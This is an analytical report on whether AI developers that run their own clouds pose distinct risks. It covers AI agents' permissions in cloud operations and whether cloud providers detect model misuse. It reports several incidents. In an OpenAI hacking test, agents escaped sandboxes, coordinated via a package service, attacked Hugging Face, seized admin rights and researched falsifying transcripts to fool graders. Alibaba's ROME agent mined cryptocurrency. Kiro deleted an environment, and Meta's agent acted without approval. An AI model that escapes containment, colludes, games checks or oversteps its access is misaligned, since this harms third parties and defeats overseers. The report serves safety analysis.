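The evidence about neoclouds compares small clouds with large ones, but assessing integrated developers requires comparing Google's model on Google's cloud with, for example, Anthropic's model on Amazon's. A large, experienced cloud company guards the machines in both cases. The remaining difference is that Google's security team might use Google's own model for part of its work, and a strong security team is less reassuring if it relies on the model that threatens the cloud.

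Integrated developers also rent some of their computing from other companies. Nanos and colleagues list Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that rent chips from neoclouds. SpaceX rents computing power to Google as well as to Anthropic, and both Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, are building capacity for Microsoft, as Prior reports. If Google runs Gemini on a neocloud, the model's weights face much the same risk there as Claude's would.

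Size has not guaranteed good security. In the tests by Nanos and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure passed four checks for outdated software that a low-rated neocloud failed, but Azure's driver for Nvidia chips was too old in two of the environments they tried. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list breaches from November 2026 at two smaller AI companies, Lightning AI and Fireworks. The Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The same list includes a worldwide outage of Microsoft 365, which shows how widely one large company's failure can spread, though it was not a break-in.

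The argument that a company will be more careful because it has more to lose applies only to dangers its managers recognize. If a model hides its aims, the fear of losing customers gives the company no particular reason to withhold authority from that model. A large cloud also saves more by automating its operations than a small one. Separate divisions may not stay separate, since the chief executive can merge their work, and a single project to automate both would bring the same model into each.

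Even if integration makes an accident less likely, it could make the accident worse, so better security alone can't establish that integrated developers are safer. The expected harm is roughly the chance that a misaligned model captures a cloud multiplied by the harm that would follow. If capturing a large public cloud would do 50 times as much harm as capturing a neocloud, integration would have to make capture more than 50 times less likely to reduce the expected harm. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either the chance or the harm.

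### Facts that would decide between the three views

| What to find out | Would favor the distinct-danger view | Would favor the permissions view | Would favor the safer-when-integrated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models can change a public cloud's software | Mostly the owner's own model | Own and bought models, on equal terms | None from the research division |
| Who first notices a model's misuse of a lab's rented machines | Often the cloud provider | Almost always the lab, or nobody | Usually nobody at a small provider |
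| How hard a well-run cloud is to break into | Hard, even for the best models | Easy for the best models | Hard, while small clouds stay easy |
| Where renting labs put their weights | With large, secure clouds | Makes little difference | With many small clouds |

The answers could change as models improve. As long as the best models can break into a badly run neocloud but not into Amazon's or Google's cloud, both the authority an integrated developer grants its models and the weakness of small suppliers matter a lot. If models become able to break into any cloud from outside, the permissions view would also need to change, because a model's formal permissions would no longer limit what it could do. Oversight would then matter most, especially whether someone could detect a rogue model and cut off its machines in time.

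## What AI models now do in running data centers, security and internal engineering

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all use AI models to help run their clouds, but the models' authority varies widely. Some only propose code or give advice, and a person decides whether to use it. Others change live systems, either within narrow limits or with all the permissions of the engineer who started them. The companies publish much more about what their models achieve than about what the models are allowed to do, so some of the best evidence about permissions comes from accidents.

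### Scheduling jobs

Google uses software called Borg to decide which machine in its data centers runs each job. Poor choices waste capacity. For example, if jobs use all of a machine's processors but only half its memory, no other job can use the rest of the memory. Borg chooses among the machines that have room partly by using simple rules called heuristics.

In May 2025, Google announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a better heuristic that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google had by then used it for more than a year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how a fast model, Gemini Flash, suggests a wide range of programs, while the stronger Gemini Pro adds more considered ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each program. The programs go into a database, and an evolutionary algorithm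 picks which ones to show the models in the next round, so that the models can improve on what has worked.

AlphaEvolve proposed a rule that Google's staff installed in Borg, which applies it. For this work, the agent needs permission to run experiments but not to change the scheduler, so it is a user of the infrastructure and does not run Borg.

A scheduling rule that people can read is easier to control than an agent that places jobs live. Engineers can check the code line by line, replay past jobs to see where the rule would have put them, and restore the old rule if something goes wrong. The rule also gives the same answer in the same circumstances. Google DeepMind lists predictability and ease of debugging among the advantages of such a rule. A live agent would choose each step as it went, based on what it had just read. Nobody could review those choices in advance, and a model that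 recognized a test might behave differently outside it. A misaligned model could try to hide a flaw in a rule it wrote, but that would be hard to do in a short, simple rule.

This protection weakens as a model's proposals become longer or harder to understand. By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a "core component" of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It had reduced unnecessary writes to storage by 20% in Spanner, a database that Google also sells to cloud customers, by improving how Spanner reorganizes stored data. In two days, it found better rules for managing caches (fast temporary storage), work that had previously taken people months. It also proposed a circuit for Google's AI chips that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described as counterintuitive. Engineers can still verify that such a circuit gives correct results, but they have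 to rely more on that check and less on their own understanding.

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers can use it to improve their own programs but not to change Borg.

Another model does influence Borg's live decisions. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a system that predicts how much longer each virtual machine will run and updates the prediction while the machine is running. In one example, it predicts that a new virtual machine will last 0.2 days. If the machine is still running after a day, the prediction rises to four more days, and after a week it rises to ten. A fixed algorithm uses these predictions to group virtual machines that should finish at about the same time, which leaves more servers empty. Nobody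 approves each placement, but the model can only supply a number, so a bad prediction would mostly waste server space.

People still make the largest decisions about computing capacity. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in an interview in autumn 2026 that frontier research gets capacity first and that the cloud business gives up short-term revenue as a result, according to 龙's Chinese account, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. This supports the assumption that an integrated developer can shift computing from its cloud business to its own models, though here managers made the choice.

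### Cooling and repair

In 2016, DeepMind reported on a model that recommended settings for cooling equipment in Google's data centers. Staff carried out the recommendations but found this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, Google had let the system directly control the cooling in several data centers. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy. A local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take back control at any time.

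This system was a specialized neural network, not a general-purpose model. It had operator authority over the cooling but no access to the servers' data. A serious failure could have forced servers to shut down. The staff stopped carrying out each recommendation themselves because this was too much work, and people who review code written by coding agents face similar pressure.

Microsoft has automated part of server repair. In 2020, its engineers described Narya, a system that predicts which Azure servers are about to fail and chooses a response, such as moving virtual machines elsewhere or giving the server no new work. It learns from the results which responses interrupt customers least, and it reduced interruptions by 26% compared with fixed rules. Narya operates infrastructure without human approval each time, but it can only choose from a short list of actions.

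Machine learning systems had some control over large clouds years before today's frontier models. These older systems are weak evidence for the distinct-danger view, because that view concerns general-purpose agents that can run any command their permissions allow.

### Finding flaws and responding to alerts

Security agents often need wider access than an AI system that controls cooling. An agent that looks for security flaws has to read source code, and one that responds to a break-in may need to disconnect a server or suspend an account.

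Google's Big Sleep agent searches widely used software for unknown flaws, and a human expert checks each finding before Google reports it. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, also writes the repairs. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers had reviewed every fix before submitting it. Both agents were advisers and infrastructure users. The Chrome team's bug fixes are fully automated, so some model-written code could reach users without anyone reading it, unless a person still approves each release.

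In November 2025, Amazon described a system called Autonomous Threat Analysis, in which one group of AI agents attacks a test copy of Amazon's systems and another develops ways to detect the attacks. A person must approve any change to the real defenses. The agents can therefore do a lot of damage to the copy without having authority over the live cloud.

Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype from August 2025, reverse-engineers unfamiliar programs to decide whether they are malicious. In a test on Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. It also wrote the first analysis at Microsoft, by a person or a machine, that was strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware. If blocking automatically follows such an agent's verdict, the verdict is effectively an action on customers' computers, even though the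 agent doesn't change the cloud itself.

Most of these examples date from 2025, and models have become much better at security since then. The examples show that the companies at first kept people in charge of most decisions, but they are only weak evidence of what security agents are permitted to do now.

### How much of the code AI writes

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote and engineers reviewed 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% in fall 2025 and 25% in October 2024. Agents and engineers together completed one complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

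*Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Pichai called this percentage "meaningless" in the autumn interview because AI now influences all the code that Google works on. Google now follows other measures, including rollbacks, in which engineers withdraw a change after releasing it. Pichai said rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. That suggests the code contains fewer obvious mistakes, but it isn't evidence about deliberate flaws, because engineers would have no reason to roll back a change if its hidden flaw caused no trouble.

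Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. Murphy-Hill et al. (2026) provide better evidence of how its engineers use coding agents. They studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company was introducing Anthropic's Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted the agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The tools spread mainly through social networks, and engineers who did more coding were more likely to keep using them.

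Amazon's managers set a target for 80% of staff to use AI coding tools every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Companies that rent their computing report similar shares of AI-generated code. Anthropic told Fortune in March 2026 that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). A high share therefore doesn't distinguish developers that run their own clouds from those that rent.

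EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that Google's percentage covers only its new code. The figure also combines all kinds of software, so a model might write most of the code for an internal expense form and almost none for the hypervisor, or the reverse. The figure doesn't measure how much authority the models have, either. A model that writes a change isn't operating infrastructure if an engineer has to approve the change before release.

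That approval means little if nobody reads the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code. This is one anonymous employee's impression and may not describe the whole company. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have brought down the company's database.

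### Agents in live operations

During an outage, engineers have less time to review an agent's proposed actions, and waiting for their approval can prolong the outage. Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents for outage response and use them internally.

Amazon introduced AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025. After an alarm, it examines logs and recent software changes to look for the cause, then proposes a solution. Amazon said the agent had already handled thousands of internal incidents and identified the cause in an estimated 86% of them. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, announced in May 2025, can also carry out repairs, such as restarting a program. Administrators can require it to ask for approval first or let it act alone.

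Either agent is an infrastructure user when a customer runs it on the customer's own programs, but it becomes an infrastructure operator if a team at Microsoft or Amazon gives it authority over one of the cloud's own services. The product's name and standard settings are therefore weak evidence of its authority inside the company that makes it.

### The December 2025 disruption at AWS

The clearest public example of an agent changing a live cloud service is from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing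 system* describes the Financial Times report in detail.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers would normally have needed a second person to approve a change like this, but in this case they didn't. Several employees described another incident, which involved a different coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", said engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening.

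Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Kiro asks for authorization by default. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more often.

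Amazon said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon had earlier said the disruption was in mainland China. Computing, storage, databases and AI services continued to work, and no customers contacted Amazon about the disruption. Amazon first said the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

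These accounts agree that an agent had overly broad permissions and that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but its later decision to require peer review for access to live systems suggests that the earlier rules were too weak. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who would count as a peer or whether the rule applied to an agent's access.

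Kiro operated infrastructure in this case, but only for one minor service. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could change the hypervisor or the identity system. The incident is evidence that integrated developers let models change some of the software in their public clouds, but not that models control the layers that all tenants depend on.

Nolan describes a similar accident involving a cloud customer. An engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop made the live system look safe to delete, and the agent destroyed the site's network and its database, which held years of course data. AWS staff later helped Grigorev restore the data. The agent was acting as a cloud customer, so it could damage only what Grigorev's account controlled.

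### Later incidents at Amazon and Meta

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, customers could not check out or see prices and account information for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before a managers' meeting about the outages.

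The note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", in which one mistake affected a large part of the system. It also said safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

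Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve a tool, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI, and said the incidents had nothing to do with AWS.

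If Amazon's account is correct, the AI tool had no authority over the shopping site and only gave advice to an engineer, who made the change. The advice still contributed to an incident because the engineer trusted it and the safeguards failed.

In 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information reports that this led to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorized to see it, and triggered a major security alert. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

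The incident is useful as evidence about internal deployment, but it isn't an example of an integrated developer's model harming tenants, because Meta has no public cloud. The agent needed only permission to post on a forum to contribute to a security failure elsewhere in the company.

### Why these accidents are not evidence of misalignment

The accidents at Amazon and Meta show how much a mistaken or overconfident agent could affect, but they do not show that any of the models was pursuing an aim of its own. Kiro may have deleted the AWS environment because that seemed the quickest way to make the requested changes. The tool involved in Amazon's retail incident made an ordinary error by relying on an old document.

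Meta's agent is a less clear case because it acted without approval. If its training made it tend to finish tasks without asking, that could be a mild form of misalignment. But the engineer's instructions may have been unclear, or the agent may have had the wrong settings. The public accounts of these incidents don't describe a model repeatedly working toward the same unintended goal or hiding what it had done, either of which would be evidence of the kind of misalignment that the distinct-danger view describes.

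An absence of suspicious accidents is not very reassuring, because a misaligned model with wide permissions might avoid causing outages so as not to draw attention to itself. Accidents are therefore better evidence about the access such a model would start with than about how likely it is to exist.

### Whose models do this work

Google mostly uses its own AI models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and the company's engineers use Gemini to write code. However, The Decoder cites a Business Insider report that Google lets some DeepMind employees use Claude Code.

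Microsoft depends much more on other companies' models. It gave its engineers access to Claude Code in December 2025, and Windows Central reports that it also opened the tool to project managers and designers. Thousands of its developers used Claude Code before Microsoft began canceling most of the licenses, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. Microsoft wanted them to use GitHub Copilot CLI instead, and The Decoder's sources said saving money was a major reason for the switch.

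TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* reports that Microsoft engineers had until June 30, 2026, to stop using Claude Code but could still use Claude models through Copilot CLI. Microsoft also has access to OpenAI's frontier model and rights to its technology until 2032, without paying royalties (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The companies ended their exclusive arrangement in April 2026, so OpenAI can now sell its services through any cloud.

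Microsoft's own models are becoming a more realistic alternative. Nadella said that millions of developers had used its MAI-Code-1-Flash model in GitHub Copilot, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. He also said that Microsoft was building a system in which "every model is substitutable". The system keeps an agent's memory and available actions separate from the model that directs it. That would make it easier to replace a model that Microsoft no longer trusted, but a new model could also take over its predecessor's permissions before anyone has reconsidered them.

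Kiro is Amazon's product, but it ran on Anthropic's Claude models at its launch in July 2025. Public accounts of the December disruption don't name the model involved, but it may well have been Claude. If so, the best-known case of an integrated developer's agent disrupting its own cloud involved a model from a renting lab. Amazon now has Ergo, but it has a reason to keep using outside models for difficult work because Ergo performs poorly on very long tasks.

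This weakens the contrast between cloud owners and renters at Microsoft and Amazon, since Claude could help write software for both companies' clouds, as the permissions view suggests. Each company would still control the account the model used and could withdraw its permissions without Anthropic's agreement. That makes Anthropic a supplier to the cloud owner, which doesn't need a second company's approval for what the model does.

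Public evidence shows that Gemini helps write and improve Google's own systems, but not that it can change Google Cloud's shared software without a person's approval.

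## Whether a separate cloud provider acts as a check on a lab's models

The view that AI developers with their own clouds pose a distinct danger assumes that a separate cloud provider would notice or stop at least some misuse that an integrated developer would miss. The best evidence on this comes from incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents did things their developers had not intended. No published account of the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describes a cloud provider raising the alarm. Alibaba's cloud firewall did raise an alarm, but Alibaba had also trained the model, so the warning did not come from a separate provider.

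### What a provider can see

The provider has a record of every request a tenant makes to the control plane, including which account made it, when, and what it was for, such as starting 500 machines, creating a new administrator or opening a service to the internet. The provider also keeps usage records for billing, and can see which internet addresses the tenant's machines exchange data with and how much, though encryption usually hides the content.

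Some kinds of misuse would show up in these records. A provider might notice a tenant's machines contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses in an hour, or exchanging data with a site that coordinates cryptocurrency mining.

The provider normally doesn't look inside a tenant's machines, so it doesn't see a model's prompts, its written reasoning or the commands it runs. An engineer who controls the hypervisor could often read a machine's memory, but contracts and privacy laws restrict this, and some tenants use encryption that prevents it. The provider sees even less when a lab rents whole servers without a hypervisor. Usually, then, only the lab has the records that best show what a model was trying to do.

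A 2025 case that did not involve misaligned models shows how a provider is limited when it does not look at its customers' data. The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's data, using its own business records, such as how much storage the customer used, and then shut off some of the services. Microsoft was able to act, but it relied on journalists to learn what the data might contain.

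### What a provider can do, and why it might hold back

A provider can refuse a customer's request for more machines, block traffic to an address, suspend an account or shut off everything the customer runs. Cloud contracts commonly allow suspension when a customer's activity threatens the cloud or other people.

A cloud provider's power to stop a lab's jobs is hard to use precisely. The provider might see that a lab is running 300 large jobs, but it usually can't tell which of them involve the dangerous model. It would need the lab's help to identify them, or it would have to stop a lot of legitimate work as well.

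A separate cloud provider would also have commercial reasons to hesitate before inspecting or stopping a lab's jobs. A frontier lab may be one of its largest customers, and the provider may own part of the lab. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Stopping a training run because of a false alarm could waste days of work on thousands of chips. The cloud owners also compete with the labs, so a provider that examined a lab's jobs closely might be accused of spying on a rival. Other customers would notice too, since many chose their cloud partly because it promised not to look at their work.

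The shortage of AI chips gives a provider less reason to avoid confronting a lab, because if it lost the lab's business it could soon rent the machines to somebody else. A provider also has much more reason to act when its own network or its other customers are in danger, so it would probably move faster against an agent attacking its hypervisor than against one quietly ruining a lab's research.

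### Two checks that can fail together

A separate cloud provider that misses half of all serious misuse would still halve the number of cases that nobody catches, if its failures are unrelated to the lab's. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab misses 20% of serious misuse of its models, or 200 out of 1,000 cases. The provider would catch 100 of those 200, leaving 100 cases, or 10% of the total, undetected.

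Now suppose that 80% of the lab's misses, or 160 cases, have a cause that makes the provider miss them too. The provider also misses half of the remaining 40, so both miss 180 cases, or 18%, which is hardly better than the 20% the lab misses alone.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, the lab and the provider might use the same security product, or the provider might accept the lab's explanation of an alarm.

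The provider also has to stop the misuse it notices. If it stops only half of those cases in time, the share of cases that nobody stops rises to 15% when the failures are independent and 19% when they have a common cause.

The same arithmetic applies to two teams inside one company. An integrated developer's cloud security team, if it has its own staff, tools and records, could be a better check than a separate provider that tends to miss the same problems as the lab. Separate ownership helps to the extent that it makes the two teams less likely to fail for the same reason.

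### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but could get software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and then to get onto the internet. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

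Three researchers from the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned, so the case is closer to the distinct-danger scenario than the accidents at Amazon were. Still, the agents had the narrow aim of passing the test.

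OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | The internet, in earlier training and testing | An OpenAI team, at around that time | OpenAI describes no halt |
| June 26–27 | Administrator control of Artifactory, and other machines in the research network | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which picked up the network activity | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
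| July 4–5 | Artifactory, which went down under heavy agent activity | OpenAI's monitoring systems | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | 41 of Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Administrator rights in OpenAI's own cloud cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | OpenAI shut down the test |

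The alert that led to the response came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Most of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in between. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Just before 16:00, they took full control of one of the cluster's machines and later created a new administrator account in Artifactory.

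The agents also created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. These accept traffic from the internet and distribute it among machines. OpenAI says the load balancers could have exposed a limited part of its internal research systems to outsiders.

The gap of five and a half hours suggests that OpenAI lacked a quick way to stop the tests after an alarm, and it is now building tools to do so. A cloud provider could have suspended the account within minutes, but only if someone had decided to. OpenAI's own administrators could presumably have cut the machines off just as quickly.

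Finding every copy of a model took much longer. OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by July 23, but it then found another version still in light use and stopped it on July 29. A separate cloud provider would have had even more trouble finding every copy.

### What OpenAI's cloud host did and could have done

OpenAI's report doesn't name the company that hosted the cluster, and it describes no warning, suspension or other action by that company. It does describe the roles of Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes Artifactory) and the security firm CrowdStrike, so it would probably also mention a warning from the host, though OpenAI could have left one out.

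The report also does not describe any access to the cloud provider's own hypervisor or control plane code, or to other tenants' machines. OpenAI was using a managed cluster, where the provider runs the software that coordinates the machines and the customer administers its own jobs. The cluster's administrator is therefore still only a user of the underlying cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* accurately describes the result as administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

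Agents that took over much of a lab's research cluster did not, as far as anyone has reported, take over the cloud it ran on. This is limited support for the view that developers with their own clouds pose a distinct danger. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents tried to get any further, and a developer with its own cloud could put the same boundary between its research machines and its public cloud.

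The cloud provider probably had some of the relevant information, since creating a load balancer and reading secrets from a cloud storage service both require requests to the provider's control plane. The July 19 alert concerned unusual identity and access requests, which a provider also normally records. But the agents were using valid credentials, so to the provider the activity looked like a customer's administrator opening a service to the internet, which customers do routinely. OpenAI was more likely to recognize the activity as wrong because it knew what those accounts were for.

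The June 27 alert shows how a lab and a cloud provider could share a blind spot. OpenAI's staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. If the provider had noticed the activity and asked OpenAI about it, the same staff could have given that answer. A test of hacking ability looks like an attack even when it is going as planned, so either company could explain alarming activity as part of the test.

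Separate records kept by the cloud provider might have been more useful than a separate alarm. The agents extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a provider's record of account activity would be much harder for a sandboxed agent to alter than its own transcript.

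The account of who noticed what on July 19 comes from OpenAI itself. The outside researchers did not review the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the company's investigation, and they did not check the claims in its report.

### Modal and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face also involved Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing to software developers and was not OpenAI's host. One of Modal's customers had left a testing environment open, allowing anyone on the internet to run programs in it. OpenAI's agents found it, took full control of the customer's container (an isolated package in which a program runs) and used it as a base for the attack. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said that "Modal's platform wasn't compromised", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report,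 and OpenAI gave the same account in its own report.

Modal's isolation therefore limited what the agents could reach, even though they had complete control inside one tenant's container. That protection works whether or not anyone at the provider is watching. But the agents first ran commands in the container on July 9 and were still using it on July 13, and neither Bubna's statements nor OpenAI's report describes Modal raising an alarm. Reuters made Modal's involvement public on July 28 (Fortune, 2026).

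Hugging Face, the victim, was the outside company that noticed the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its system for detecting unusual activity, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the break-in. Hugging Face published the disclosure three days before OpenAI's July 19 alert, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's records then helped OpenAI work out what had happened. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. This is good evidence that a second company's records can be valuable, but it doesn't show that a cloud provider's would have been equally useful,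 because Hugging Face was looking at attacks on its own machines, where it could see everything.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that it ran on its own machines. A cloud provider's security team could face the same refusals if it depended on a lab's model. If the provider used that model to monitor the same lab, its checks and the lab's own might also share the model's faults.

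### Test breaches at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them.

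The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Claude mostly assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

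In this case, dividing the work between two companies helped to create the problem and didn't provide a second check. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

No outsider raised an alarm either. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. In one run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets. A cloud provider's abuse team would normally want to know about scanning on that scale, but Anthropic mentions no warning from whoever hosted the machines. The model eventually stopped on its own after identifying the system it had broken into as part of a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

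One outside system did act when another Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. PyPI could examine the package directly, which a cloud provider can rarely do with a tenant's programs.

Meta's case was similar. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company and changed its internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), which questions Meta's safeguards, attributes the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside tester. Meta owns very large data centers, but that had no effect on the mistake in Irregular's setup.

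Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organization during tests with Irregular. That would be separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own environment. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source.

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, criticizing all three companies. She was surprised that the labs took so long to notice such behavior and weren't watching the tests as they happened. Her criticism applies as much to a lab that owns its data centers as to one that rents them.

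The Irregular cases are a weaker test of whether cloud providers act as a check than OpenAI's July incident. The published accounts don't identify the cloud that hosted the test machines, and its owner might have supplied Irregular without dealing directly with the lab. In that case, a warning would have had to go through Irregular to reach the people responsible for the model.

### The ROME incident at Alibaba

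The clearest case of a cloud company's security system catching a model comes from Alibaba, an integrated developer. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, research teams within the company developed ROME, an experimental agent with 30 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

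*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a security service that checks network traffic, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The research team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent had been running code. The agent had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside address. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks required neither.

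The first warning came from the firewall, but the researchers needed the training records to learn that their own agent was responsible. An outside provider would not normally have seen those records.

The ROME case supports the permissions view because it is evidence that two checks can work within one company if they use separate tools. The firewall wasn't part of the training system, and nothing in the paper suggests that ROME had any authority over it. The result might have been different if ROME had been helping to run the firewall.

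A lab that rents its computing can often buy the same kind of managed firewall from its cloud provider, so the ROME case doesn't show that integrated developers generally detect misuse better than outside providers do. Cryptocurrency mining is also a familiar sign of a break-in, so security products look for it. ROME was a fairly small model, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to disguise its traffic from the firewall. A more capable model trying to avoid attention could choose activities that look like normal work.

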